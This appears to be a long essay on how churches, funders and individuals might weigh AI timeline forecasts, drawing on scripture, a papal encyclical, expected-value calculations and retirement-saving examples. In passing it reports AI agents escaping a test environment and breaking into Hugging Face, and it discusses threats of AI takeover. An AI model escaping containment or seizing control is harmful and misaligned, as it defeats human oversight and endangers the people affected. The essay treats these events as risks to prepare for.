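All these teachers reason in roughly the same way. People don't know when the end will come, but some conduct is right whenever it comes, so the best preparation is to live that way now. Someone who visits a housebound neighbour every Tuesday is doing good whether transformative AI arrives in 2027, in 2038 or never, and METR's report on Anthropic gives her no reason to stop. Some secular campaigners for a pause reach a similar conclusion when they look for work that makes sense under every plausible timeline.

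This argument is powerful because it doesn't depend on anybody's forecast, but it is limited because it doesn't help people choose between two good things. The church council with the legacy can train ministers or support members who lose their jobs. Both are acts of love and would be right at any date, but which does more good depends partly on when AI arrives. The rule forbids spending the money out of panic, but it doesn't settle how to divide the money between the two.

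AI also differs from the end of the world in these texts because people are building it. Pasenadi's answer was wise because nothing in his treasury could stop old age. Ministers can do something about AI by paying for inspectors, passing laws or negotiating a slower pace, and it matters a great deal to that work whether they have two years or twenty. In Matthew, just after Jesus says that nobody knows the hour, he adds that a householder who knew when the thief was coming would have stayed awake. He is explaining why people must always be ready, but a forecast would clearly have helped the householder.

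The Bible has other stories in which a forecast helps. In Genesis, Joseph predicts seven years of plenty followed by seven of famine, and Pharaoh has him store a fifth of each good harvest. Habits that are right in any year would not have been enough on their own to prepare Egypt so well. Jonah warns Nineveh that it will fall in forty days. The people repent, God spares the city, and Jonah is furious, perhaps because he looks like a false prophet. The AI Futures Project could look wrong in the same way if its warnings helped bring about a slowdown.

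The distinction between ends that people can alter and ends they cannot is not this clear. Rav thought the Messiah's arrival depended on how people behaved, and Rabbi Zeira thought that calculating the date could delay it. But the means they had in mind were repentance, good deeds and turning one's attention elsewhere, none of which requires a schedule. Containing a swarm of AI agents does require one, because engineers need time to find the flaws in a test environment before the agents do.

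A believer can therefore keep the old advice by first asking whether the best choice would change if the date moved by ten years. A shift of that size would not change the choice to sit with the dying, feed people or tell the truth. It probably would change decisions about a new training college or a law on AI that takes three years to draft, and refusing to look at forecasts in those cases would be carelessness rather than faith.

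### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV tries to combine urgency and patience in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, or formal letter of Church teaching. The Dicastery for Laity, Family and Life links the letter's publication on 25 May 2026 to the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, the 1891 encyclical on the conditions of industrial workers (*Magnifica Humanitas*, 2026). Leo hopes to protect humanity, which he calls magnificent and "inhabited by God", through honesty, respect for workers, peace and a fairer society.

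In paragraph 6, he warns against letting a "succession of emergencies" decide the direction people take. In the past year, the attack on Hugging Face in July, Amodei's essay in September and then METR's report all deserved attention, but none of them determined a diocese's purpose. A diocese that rewrote its plans after each one would have spent its energy on planning and let technology companies and journalists set its priorities.

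Leo's model for rebuilding institutions is Nehemiah, who led the shared rebuilding of Jerusalem (paragraphs 7 to 10 and 13). In the biblical book, Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court, hears that the city's walls lie in ruins. He prays for about four months before asking the king for leave to go. When he arrives, he inspects the damage at night without telling anyone his plans. He then persuades the inhabitants to divide the work. Priests, goldsmiths, perfumers and one man's daughters each repair a stretch of wall, often the part nearest their own home. When enemies threaten to attack, half of Nehemiah's men stand guard while the other half build. He also makes the nobles return the fields they have taken from poor families in debt, before the wall is finished.

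Nehemiah's builders completed the wall in 52 days, so he is a model of patience only in his method. He took his time deciding what to do and shared out the work, and then everybody built very fast. Patience in method means consulting the people who will have to live with the result, giving each group a part it can manage, and refusing to postpone justice until the emergency is over. A church can work like that on a project with a close deadline.

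In paragraph 14, Leo rejects both naive enthusiasm and unfounded fear, which leaves room for well-founded fear. Christiano fears a swarm of AI systems overthrowing a government. Whether that fear is well founded depends on evidence about AI systems, so the encyclical can't settle it.

Leo also calls a slower pace of adoption an urgent need. If schools, employers and hospitals introduce AI before anyone has decided who is responsible for its mistakes, the decision to introduce it will be hard to reverse, so people have to ask for a slower pace early. Urgency about governance and patience in method therefore support each other, since the rules allow time for the consultation.

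This demand covers only part of the problem. A parish or a Catholic hospital can control how fast it adopts AI, but the slowdown that Amodei and employees of AI companies have discussed concerns development, which happens inside the companies. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so slower adoption by schools and hospitals would not have stopped them.

Leo's own language is in slight tension with his warning about emergencies. The Order of the Holy Sepulchre's *Choosing the Path of Nehemiah* describes the launch of his encyclical as the first time a pope had attended the official presentation of his own encyclical. There, Leo said that AI "must be disarmed", and he admitted that he had deliberately chosen a strong word to capture attention. He evidently thinks that leaders may use alarming language to get people's attention, provided that they don't then run the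 institution in a state of alarm. That distinction is defensible, but a tired priest who hears his bishop say that AI must be disarmed may find it hard to apply.

### Whether people can end the world

Christians' attitudes to AI forecasts also depend on whether they believe God would let humanity destroy itself. In *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a Catholic priest argues that God might. He trained in electronic engineering and is studying for a doctorate in theology at Durham University. He borrows Ord's picture of humanity as an adolescent, old enough to get into serious trouble. He also borrows other writers' Latin name for the power people gained with the atomic bomb, *potestas annihilationis* (the power to annihilate), and counts AI that does not share human aims among its newer forms.

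The priest first argues that Christians may hope for a very long future. Jesus set no time limit when he sent his disciples to all nations. According to the second letter of Peter, Jesus has not yet returned because God is patient and is giving more people time to repent. In Genesis, God promises Abraham as many descendants as there are stars. If the Church is still in its earliest days, the priest writes, it may one day have saints, music and ways of praying that nobody can now imagine, just as Saint Peter could not have imagined the basilica that stands where he died.

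He then argues that the date of the end is not fixed. He follows Christopher Hays and other scholars, who find in early Christian writers the belief that people's prayers and conduct can hasten or delay it. Tertullian, for example, described Christians praying for its delay. If human conduct matters that much, people can also fail, and the priest thinks that humanity as a whole can waste its vocation just as a person can. He therefore sees no reason to presume that Christ would return just in time to prevent an extinction that people caused.

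This view lets the priest combine trust in God with caution. Jesus first told his disciples to travel without money or a bag, but when their mission had become more dangerous, he told them to take both. The priest thinks Christians must now make a similar adjustment. He also thinks love for their descendants can move them to accept sacrifices that secular arguments about the future often fail to inspire.

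A former Catholic in the comments objects that scripture rules out human extinction. The creeds say Christ will come to judge the living and the dead, Paul writes of believers who will still be alive then, and Jesus promises that the gates of Hades will not prevail against his Church. The commenter takes this to mean that humanity will survive until Christ returns. The priest replies that theologians have long reconciled God's plans with individuals' freedom to fail, and that people of deep faith still look both ways before crossing a road. The commenter answers that the cases differ because scripture says some individuals will be lost but never says the whole species might be.

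The commenter's reading of the Bible is the stronger one, but the disagreement matters less than either side suggests. Even if God guarantees that some people will be alive at the end, he has not promised that there will be eight billion of them, or that they will be free. Jerusalem fell and plagues killed a large part of Europe without breaking any such promise. A Christian who is sure that humanity will survive still has ample reason to prevent a catastrophe short of extinction. Another commenter adds that being certain of success does not excuse idleness, since a prophecy can come true through people's own efforts.

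Jon Askonas, who teaches politics at Catholic University, takes the opposite view of human power. In Comment's *Building a Future in the Face of the Apocalypse*, he says Christians believe that "we do not have the power to end the world" and cannot create heaven on earth either. Renn (2024) discussed the piece with him in a podcast of the same name. Askonas draws on a 1950 book by the Catholic philosopher Josef Pieper, who argued that modern stories of progress and doom are parts of the Christian story about the end, taken out of context. Askonas sees the idea of a godlike AI that makes people immortal as a copy of Christ's return, and the fear of an AI doomsday as a copy of the Last Judgement. In the original story, catastrophe and salvation come together. Without the salvation, he thinks, people swing between utopia and terror and end up paralysed.

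Askonas's remedy is hope, which he distinguishes from optimism. An optimist collects reasons to think things will go well, whereas a person with hope does good even when disaster seems likely, because she trusts that God is in charge of the outcome. He regards two common reactions as forms of despair: trying to save the world by any means, and giving up to enjoy the time left. His favourite example is Chartres Cathedral. King Louis IX of France attended its consecration in 1260, the year followers of the abbot Joachim of Fiore expected an age of history to end.

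Chartres is a lovely example but weak evidence. The builders had started more than sixty years earlier, after a fire, so the consecration in 1260 shows little about whether the prophecy would have stopped them from beginning the work. That same year, crowds in Italy marched from town to town, whipping themselves in penance. Askonas also reads the foolish bridesmaids as putting off their preparations because they doubted that the groom would come. That reading suits the wicked servant better, because the foolish bridesmaids turned up on time but planned for too short a wait.

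Askonas criticizes "AI safetyism", which he lists beside degrowth socialism and extreme Christian nationalism as politics infected by apocalyptic thinking. He worries that people who believe the end of history is at stake will justify anything, including global control of technology. This is a serious objection to a world government with power over every computer, but it hardly applies to an audit of Anthropic, a liability law or better security for a test environment. Pieper himself recommended "prophylactic [preventive] and curative action". Askonas also points out that on hurricane coasts the worst harm comes when uncertain forecasts leave people unprepared, which is a good argument for improving the forecasts.

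The priest and Askonas disagree about whether humanity can destroy itself, but both want Christians to build things that will last and to resist panic. Their disagreement matters more when preventing extinction would require heavy sacrifices. If extinction is a real possibility, Christians have reason to accept those sacrifices. If God has ruled it out, AI is one of many evils to fight, along with war, hunger and disease, and Christians have to divide their attention among them.

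### When patience becomes an excuse

Prime Matters, a Christian site, suggests that constant prediction may be a way of avoiding the work that needs doing. Routine work can also be a way of avoiding the subject of AI. A committee that finds it frightening or dull can keep arranging the summer fair and call that faithfulness. In the parable of the talents, the master throws out the servant who took no risks and buried the money he was given, even though he lost none of it.

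Martin Luther King Jr. responded to a call for this kind of patience in April 1963, after eight white clergymen in Birmingham, Alabama, called the civil rights protests there untimely. He wrote from jail that "this 'Wait' has almost always meant 'Never'". He also rejected the idea that time itself cures injustice, arguing that people can use time well or badly. People who advise patience about AI are often comfortable themselves, and a warehouse worker or a teenager attached to a chatbot may have less time than they do.

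The Church's record supports both sides of this argument. Leo XIII published *Rerum novarum* after European factories had employed children for about a century, and generations of workers had lived and died without it. But Catholics still use it 135 years later. Leo XIV published his encyclical about three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, which is very quick by Vatican standards, though AI had changed a great deal in the meantime.

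Outsiders can ask a committee what it is doing now and when it expects to finish, even though they can't know its motives. When the Persian king asked Nehemiah this, Nehemiah gave a date and the king let him go. Bishop Cantú did not give a completion date when he launched the American bishops' task force on AI.

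## How a forecast changes which institutions are worth building

When Nehemiah gave the Persian king a date for his return, he mainly had to estimate how fast he could work. The founders of a training college have to estimate that too, but they also have to consider whether transformative AI will arrive before they finish. A short calculation shows that this risk should count against the college less than many people assume on Ord's forecast, but heavily on the shortest forecasts.

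### The basic rule

Under this rule, a project is worth *V* × (1 − *p*), where *V* is the estimated good it would do if nothing interrupted it and *p* is the chance that transformative AI arrives before it pays off. A community can then compare that value with the value of other uses of the money, calculated the same way.

In his Forethought essay, Ord applies this to writing a book. He allows about five years to plan it, find a publisher, write it, get it published and then wait at least another year for it to have much influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, because he feared AGI was too close, but people who now work on those threats tell him it inspired them. The 20% discount is based on his forecast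 rather than on the success of that book, which doesn't show that the next one will come out in time.

Suppose a community can fund either a one-year campaign for a law on AI or a school that trains people and takes about five years to produce results. On Ord's forecast, the school has a 20% chance of being too late, which cuts its expected value by 20%. If we ignore the small chance that AI arrives before the campaign ends, the school is the better choice only if its results would be worth more than 1.25 times as much as the campaign's (1 ÷ 0.8). If the chance of being too late were 50%, they would have to be worth more than twice as much.

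| Chance that the school is too late | Share of its value left | How many times the campaign's value it must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 20% (Ord, for five years) | 80% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 63% (Kokotajlo's older curve, to January 2033) | 37% | 2.7 |
| 80% | 20% | 5 |
| 90% | 10% | 10 |

The required value rises slowly at first and then very fast as the probability of early arrival increases. Going from 20% to 30% raises the required value from 1.25 to about 1.4, and hardly anybody can estimate the value of a school that precisely. Going from 80% to 90% doubles the required value. A community that shares Ord's view can therefore ignore most monthly revisions to other people's forecasts, but one that already thinks early arrival very likely has good reason to argue about the exact figure.

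Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they account for AI. A person's best option is often several times better than the next, so it can stay the best even after they discount its value by a fifth or even a half.

On the shortest forecasts, the campaign also needs a large discount. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts before 2028 if nobody slows it down, so a campaign that runs through 2027 could also finish too late. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival within the campaign's single year and an 80% chance within the school's five. The campaign keeps half its value and the school keeps a fifth, so the school must be worth 2.5 times as much as the campaign before discounting to match it. A planner who discounted only the school would mistakenly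 require it to be worth 5 times as much.

### What the rule leaves out

Most schools do some good before their fifth year. If this one does half of its good by the end of year three, when the chance of arrival is about 10% on Ord's forecast, it keeps 85% of its value instead of 80%. The imaginary director who closed her advice centre forgot to count early benefits like these.

The rule also assumes that transformative AI eliminates all the value of a late project. If a fraction *s* of that value remains instead, the project is worth *V* × (1 − *p* + *ps*). With a 50% chance of being too late and 40% of the value remaining, the school keeps 70% of its value and has to be only about 1.4 times as good as the campaign. For a course in today's programming tools, *s* is probably close to zero, but it can exceed 1 if AI makes a project more valuable. The council member who wants to train ministers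 thinks a town without work will need them more. If each minister does 50% more good after AI arrives, the 63% chance of early arrival makes the training scheme worth about 1.3 times its original value, so for her a shorter timeline strengthens the case for the scheme.

Growth helps slow projects too. Ord and MacAskill took years to build Giving What We Can, and Ord thinks it has had thousands of times the impact he would have had by donating alone. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, puts the effective altruism movement's past growth at 10–25% a year. After five years of growth at those rates, a community would have 1.6 to 3 times its present resources. Investing in growth would then beat spending everything now if the chance of being too late is under about 38% at the lower rate, or about 67% at the higher rate.

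Those break-even points make growth look better than it is. Movements can fade, change their values or lose their money, as the note acknowledges, and some of the past growth would have happened without any spending on recruiting.

Neglectedness, meaning how few people work on a problem, instead favors acting sooner. Ord expects more people to work on AI safety and governance later, so a person's effort counts for more now, and he thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing late. If an hour's work on AI law does twice as much good this year as it will in five years, then on his forecast a school for AI lawyers has to be 2.5 times as good as the campaign, instead of 1.25 times. The adjustment applies only to fields that are likely to attract many more people, so it does not apply to training Presbyterian ministers.

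Some people propose doing the fast work now and turning to the slow work if AI turns out to be late. This plan suits work that people can postpone with little harm, but not projects that need an unbroken run of years. A five-year school that starts in 2031 won't produce its results until 2036. Forethought's researchers accept that work aimed at short timelines can build a team that later moves on to other problems, but they also warn that some long-term projects need to start now.

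### Forethought's three scenarios

The same note examines how much difference people could make if AI arrives early, late or in between, leaving aside how likely each case is. Its milestone is AI that does all AI research and development without people, which could happen some time before the wider world changes.

If AI reaches the milestone by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will probably reach it first, in a world much like the present one. The AI safety community will have plenty of money from investments in AI companies but too little time to spend most of it well. By the end of 2035, AI will have had about a decade to spread through the economy, governments will be more used to it, and China may have taken the lead. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to be ahead, and progress after the milestone will probably be slower, giving people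 more time to react.

Forethought then separates two ways of doing good. The first is to reduce the chance that AI takes over, which is worth more the better the future would be if people kept control. The second is to improve a future in which AI does not take over, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. This is worth more the likelier people are to keep control, because improvements such as a better constitution don't help if AI takes over.

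People trying to improve the future should tentatively concentrate on AI arriving late, around 2045, because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if it has had longer to prepare. People trying to prevent a takeover should concentrate on earlier dates, and how early depends on whether they contribute labour or money. An experienced researcher or policymaker who can start today may have the most influence if AI arrives by 2027, when skilled people will be scarce. Funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well by then, because new organisations have to hire and train staff, so they should concentrate on arrival closer to 2035. By that time they may also be able to pay for large numbers of AI workers that people can still control, which would let them expand a project much faster than hiring would.

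### Where the 29% and 54% come from

To compare the dates, two Forethought researchers (Mia and Will in the note) each estimated how likely a "near-best" future would be if AI did not take over. They multiplied four probabilities: that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly everything, that no other catastrophe ruins civilisation, that enough powerful people have good values, and that those people manage to think well and bargain with one another.

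| Chance of a near-best future without an AI takeover | Arrival by 2027 | By 2035 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Will | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

For Mia, the future is worth 1.29 times as much with arrival by 2035 as with arrival by 2027 (0.27 ÷ 0.21). For Will, the ratio is about 1.54 (0.068 ÷ 0.044). So a team that could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case should prefer to work on the 2027 case only if it could cut the risk there by more than 1.29 points on Mia's figures, or 1.54 on Will's. These thresholds, which the note gives as 29% and 54% more risk reduction, assume that both dates are equally likely. If the team thought 2027 twice as likely as 2035, a smaller cut in risk than in the 2035 case could justify working on it.

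Mia and Will warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, "could easily" have made the early case look best. They initially expected the future to be better the longer AI took, but changed their minds when they considered that China would be more likely to win a later race. They think their numbers matter less than the general lesson that the value of preventing a takeover depends on what comes after it.

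Their caution is justified. Mia's figures are three to five times as high as Will's, mainly because she puts the chance that people with good enough values will hold power at 55–65%, while he puts it at 14–20%. Their ratios seem to agree more closely than the estimates behind them, but two colleagues who discuss the same considerations probably share some mistakes. The calculation also treats a merely decent future as worth almost nothing compared with a near-best one. A congregation that thinks eight billion ordinary lives matter in themselves has no reason to accept that assumption, and changing it would produce different thresholds.

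When Forethought published the note in January 2026, a new researcher had almost two years to become useful in the 2027 scenario. A researcher starting now, in December, has about one. The advice to work on early arrival therefore now suits fewer people, even though the AI Futures Project thinks early arrival is more likely than it did then.

### How long a movement takes to build

University groups recruit people into AI safety, which takes years. In early 2025, *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* told their organisers that "fieldbuilding is on a deadline". It argued that once AI can do nearly all remote jobs, AI systems will do the safety research and human researchers will be mostly redundant. It advised organisers to favour graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years, and to protect their own research time if they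 already do good research. One reader objected that people with little experience have often produced some of the best work in the field, so undergraduates may be the better choice even on a short deadline.

An organiser at the University of Chicago reached a different conclusion in a comment in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*. The organiser's group gives beginners their first research experience, so they qualify for a job at a safety organisation about a year sooner. Getting from beginner to a good research organisation still takes three years or more, which is too long for the *AI 2027* scenario. The organiser defends the work anyway because university groups have much more influence if AI is at least five years away. The organiser admits to giving short timelines less weight than most organisers do, and suspects that this belief produces the arguments for carrying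 on.

Other slow projects vary a great deal in length. Ord's forecast gives a rough idea of the risk that each one faces if somebody starts it today:

| Project | Time to pay off | Chance of being too late on Ord's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a beginner into a safety researcher | 3 years or more | 10% or more |
| Writing a book that influences people | About 5 years | 20% |
| Building a research field, as Allan Dafoe did with AI governance | About 10 years | Between 20% and 50% |
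| Reaching 10,000 members, as Giving What We Can did | Up to 17 years | Over 50% |

The last two rows overstate the danger, because both projects did a lot of good while still under way. AI governance, the study of how societies should direct and control AI, was so new ten years ago that Ord didn't know what Dafoe meant by it. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments are competing to consult them. If Dafoe had needed to be certain he had ten years before starting, those governments would have had fewer experts to consult this autumn.

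Short timelines also change how researchers share their work. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, machine-learning researchers in general have largely abandoned slow journals, and expecting human-level AI soon strongly deters safety researchers from writing papers at all. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, says someone who expects AGI within two years might feel there is no time to write. The safety community therefore built its own channels, which get results to colleagues within days. That speed is valuable if timelines are short, but if human-level AI is ten years away, the community will have spent those years talking mainly to itself instead of recruiting academics who still look for new work in journals.

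### Whether the time for building is over

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord argued that efforts to reduce threats to humanity should begin with choosing a direction, improving people's skills and attracting more people. He wanted more of this preparatory work over the following decade. That decade ended in 2024, and people disagree about whether the time for preparation is over.

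Multiplier's *Timelines to what*, a blog post from June 2026, proposes that planners ask when people will make the most important decisions about AI, instead of when AI will reach some level of ability. If governments settle the rules in 2027, a school whose first graduates arrive in 2031 will be too late to influence them, even if transformative AI doesn't come until 2035. In that case, the table's discounts for slow projects would all be too small.

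The proposal is useful, but political deadlines slip too. In November, two months after Hinton told Congress it had about a year, Amodei was still sketching what a law might contain. Governments also amend laws, and the officials who enforce and rewrite them in 2031 will need somewhere to learn the subject beforehand. A community should plan around the earlier date for work that matters only before the first big decision, such as drafting a bill, and around the later date for work that will still matter afterward.

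*The current bottleneck is political will* (2026) argues for a fast campaign. It claims that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had opened a brief window in which policymakers were paying attention, though they were still worried about the wrong risks. Its author runs a think tank that does this kind of campaigning and tells readers to discount the argument for this possible conflict of interest. The attack on Hugging Face has since supported part of the argument by giving policymakers a clearer example of the risk that AI escapes human control. But campaigners can claim a "brief window" after every new model, and policymakers were still paying attention six months later.

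Building a mass movement is a slower way to address the same problem. Leicht opposes the idea in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, but describes how people arrive at it. Some think the public already cares and needs a voice, some think the public ought to care and needs to hear why, and others have concluded that talking only to elites has failed. All of them decide that they must start building a political base immediately. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* (2026) takes their side. It responds to people who ask why millions aren't already marching if AI is so dangerous by pointing out that ChatGPT appeared less than four years ago.

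That reply is fair, but it weakens the case for relying on such a movement if AI comes early. Supporters who excuse the lack of marches because four years is too short can't also count on a mass movement by the end of next year, though they have a good argument for starting one if AI is ten years away. A small organisation that already has members, a bank account and a few contacts in government can make use of a shock within days, as Seifert's trusted adviser would, while one founded the week after has to spend its first months finding an office and a treasurer.

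### Clark's dilemma

Governments have a version of the same choice. In March 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in issue 405 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that he expected powerful AI to arrive soon, probably during the current presidential term, but worried about backing policies that make sense only if he is right (Clark, 2025).

Until then he had supported what he called "no regret" actions, which would help whether powerful AI came in 2030, 2035 or 2040. He wanted independent organisations to measure and evaluate AI systems, governments to monitor AI's effects on the economy, investment in chip factories and electricity, and better security at the leading AI companies. He then said these would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful systems arrived in late 2026 or 2027. Three stronger measures might help, but he thought people could regret each one if AI came late.

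| Bet on a short timeline | Possible cost if AI comes late |
|---|---|
| Extreme security at AI companies | Staff find the work miserable, progress slows, and companies eventually abandon the precautions |
| Compulsory outside testing before a model's release | Developers face delays, and there may be a backlash like the one over SB 1047, California's AI safety bill |
| Loud warnings about particular misuses, perhaps with demonstrations | People stop believing later warnings |

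Warnings also carry a risk whenever they are issued, because describing a misuse may give somebody the idea. Clark did not resolve this dilemma and called for a wider discussion. In context, he was taking the stronger measures more seriously than he had before, though some of his critics have treated the passage as an excuse for avoiding regulation.

Others favor policies that suit any timeline. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, told Wiblin in September 2025 that many measures against catastrophe would also make AI products more reliable and help with present harms, such as chatbots' role in teenage suicides. He prefers these "robust" measures to policies that depend on one prediction of the future.

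*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, on the other hand, lists choosing a plan that minimises regret, instead of one that maximises impact, as a common mistake. In an invented example, policy A does 10 units of good whenever AI arrives, while policy B does 100 units of good if AI comes early and 10 units of harm if it comes late. With a 20% chance of early arrival, B is worth 20 − 8 = 12 on average, slightly more than A. B is therefore the better choice, even though a government that chose it would regret it four times out of five.

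Clark's two lists are also out of date. People who want to slow AI down would regret investing in chip factories and power stations that sped it up, so this was never a no-regret policy for everyone. Meanwhile, compulsory outside checks no longer look like an extreme bet. In November, Amodei, who runs the company Clark helped to found, asked for a law requiring audits and embedded evaluators. The attack on Hugging Face shows why testing alone isn't enough, since OpenAI's agents broke out during a test. Whoever runs compulsory tests will also need better containment.

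Legislators can make some of these bets less risky. They can give a testing law an expiry date or apply it first to the most powerful models, and drop it if AI progress stalls. A company can relax its security rules, though this costs some money and hurts morale. Nobody can take back a frightening public prediction, so such predictions deserve the most care of the three.

### Hedging across a portfolio

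People who disagree about dates can work on different projects within the same community. In his July interview with Wiblin, Ord rejected blanket advice to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two, although he agreed that such work has advantages. He wants people to specialise, with some preparing for next year and others for the 2040s. He thinks it is a mistake to treat one date as certain and have everyone plan for it.

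Specialising makes sense because each of the first few people to work on something usually adds more than the hundredth. If 90 people are preparing for 2027 and 10 for 2037, another person may do more good by joining the 10, even if she thinks 2027 is more likely. People who read the same forecast and choose separately can easily all prepare for the same date, as Ord suspects the AI safety community has done.

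In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney writes that policy work inside AI companies can matter on very short timelines, while policy in China and in middle-sized powers matters more on medium and long ones. Delaney considers policy work with the US government useful on almost all timelines. Ord's example is a European alternative to American AI, which would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away but might be the most important project of all if it were ten years away.

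A good portfolio also leaves some people time to think. Ord recalls that when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their bombers, each needed proof that the other had done so. Eventually someone suggested sawing the planes in half and leaving the pieces on the runway for spy planes to see. He thinks people come up with ideas like that only after working on a problem for a long time, and that many who call a treaty on AI impossible to verify have given the question less than a day. Verification is also a good long-term investment because even a half-finished method would help governments that had to negotiate in a hurry next year.

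If a small charity's £50,000 is a tiny part of what people spend on AI safety, it can put everything into the most neglected project it understands and leave others to prepare for other timelines. The church council has to do its own hedging, because no other organisation is likely to train its ministers or look after its members if they lose their jobs. Putting a fifth of the legacy into the relief fund would make sense if the first few grants would prevent evictions and later ones would do less, and if the training scheme could still run on the other four fifths.

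### Institutions that survive most forecasts

Food banks, advice centres and congregations that visit the sick are worth running under nearly every forecast, because they do some good each year and people who lose their jobs to AI will still need them. Their leaders may need larger reserves or different volunteers, but a change in the median AI forecast is no reason to close them.

Institutions that teach flexible skills are also fairly useful under a range of forecasts. Multiplier contrasts a master's degree with research written for a distant date. The degree is little help if transformative AI comes before 2029, but it has many uses if AI comes later. Research for a late arrival requires guessing what AI development will look like then, and more people will have time to solve the same problem later. For a new college, this is a reason to teach subjects such as law, statistics or pastoral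 care rather than build a three-year course around today's AI products.

Independent evaluators like METR belong in this group too. If AI comes early, they can warn governments, and if it comes late, they will have years of measurements and trained staff. The main threat to them on either timeline is that they depend on companies to let them see the evidence, and Anthropic blacked out much of METR's.

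University AI safety groups may or may not be worth maintaining under a short forecast. *The short timelines strategy* advised even organisers who expected AI soon to find successors, write down how the group works and pass on the passwords, because handing over an active group is much easier than restarting one that has closed. This takes a few evenings and keeps the group available if AI hasn't arrived by the predicted date.

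A short forecast weakens the case for large projects that deliver nothing until they are complete. One example would be a new seminary that spends six years raising money and constructing a building before it admits any students. Its founders could reduce the risk by teaching a first class in a borrowed hall.

Organisations designed around present conditions are less worth building if AI is expected to take longer. Forethought points out that investments in today's leading AI companies are most valuable if AI comes soon, because a crash or a new competitor could wipe out their value later. The same applies to a lobby group whose only asset is its ties to the current administration, and to a campaign that has promised its donors a decisive year in 2027 and has no plan for 2028. On the other hand, supporting a promising candidate for a state legislature would probably achieve little by 2027,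 but by 2035 she could be in the Senate.

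## How a forecast changes savings, careers and family plans

A person can't hedge between short and long AI timelines the way a movement can. A movement can back a candidate who may reach the Senate by 2035 and also pay for a campaign in 2027, but a person has one career, one pension and a limited number of years in which to have children. She also bears most of the loss herself if she relies on a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

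### Why a household should be more cautious than a funder

The interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists minimising regret as a planning mistake, and for a large funder it often is one. A foundation that makes fifty risky grants can accept forty failures if the other ten do enough good. But a couple with £100,000 of savings would be foolish to stake it all on a 20% chance of getting back £700,000 and otherwise nothing. The average return is £140,000, but losing their only savings would hurt them far more than the extra money would help.

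It also matters whether people could recover from a mistake. A student who takes a year's leave can usually go back, but a man of 60 who has spent his pension has little time to build another. One reader who replied to Ord's Forethought essay handles this by choosing whichever path keeps the most options open, and recommends always doing so. That is good advice for a year or two, but someone who follows it for ten years may end up without a profession.

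### Saving for a retirement in 2050

Suppose a 43-year-old woman plans to retire in 2050, at 67. Kokotajlo's forecast, as Ord reported it, gives about a 10% chance that AI will still fall short of top human experts by then, and Kokotajlo has since shortened his timelines. By contrast, when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts in spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100 and, if it does, a median arrival year of 2050. That leaves roughly a 60% chance (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) that AGI will not have arrived when she retires.

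That 60% is only an illustration. The expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other, so multiplying the two medians does not produce the panel's own forecast. The panel also used a different definition, AI that outperforms very good professionals rather than top experts in every mainly non-physical occupation, and neither forecast covers whether a woman of 67 will need a pension.

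To make the case against saving as strong as possible, suppose that her savings will be worthless to her if AI arrives first, that they only keep pace with inflation, and that she has no other pension. She should then save until the value to her of a pound in retirement, multiplied by the chance that she will need it, equals the value of a pound today. If that chance is 10%, a pound in retirement has to be worth ten times as much to her as a pound now, which it could easily be if she would otherwise be destitute. The right amount to save depends on how fast the value of a pound rises as a person gets poorer, and the table shows results for two assumptions about this.

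| Chance that she will need the money | Retirement income to aim for, if halving her income makes each pound matter twice as much | The same, if it makes each pound matter four times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Kokotajlo's older curve) | 10% of what she spends now | 32% |
| 35% (halfway between the two forecasts) | 35% | 59% |
| 60% (rough reading of the panel) | 60% | 77% |
| 100% (no transformative AI) | 100% | 100% |

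The early forecast lowers her savings target considerably, but never to zero. On the more cautious assumption, a 10% chance of needing the money still justifies saving enough to cover about a third of her present spending. If a state pension will cover that third, she could reasonably stop adding to her private savings, provided she believes the 10% figure. If she can't tell which forecast to trust and gives them equal weight, her target rises to 59%. Matching contributions from an employer also raise the target, because each pound she puts in becomes two. With a 10% chance of needing the money, she should then aim for about 45% instead of 32%.

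### Whether money will be worth more, less or nothing

*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* recommends taking the family trip to Italy now. If AGI goes well, people will probably be so much richer by 2040 that the money saved would add little to their lives, and if it goes badly, they may be dead. This is a good argument for a holiday the family can afford, but it omits the case in which 2040 is much like today and the family needs the money for something like a new roof.

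A reader of *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* objected that saving could still make sense if AGI arrives and goes well. If $1,000 saved today grew to $1,000,000 by 2040, and there were far better things to buy by then, saving it would probably be the better choice. The reader conceded that capital might be worth nothing after AGI, and mostly wanted money for leisure anyway.

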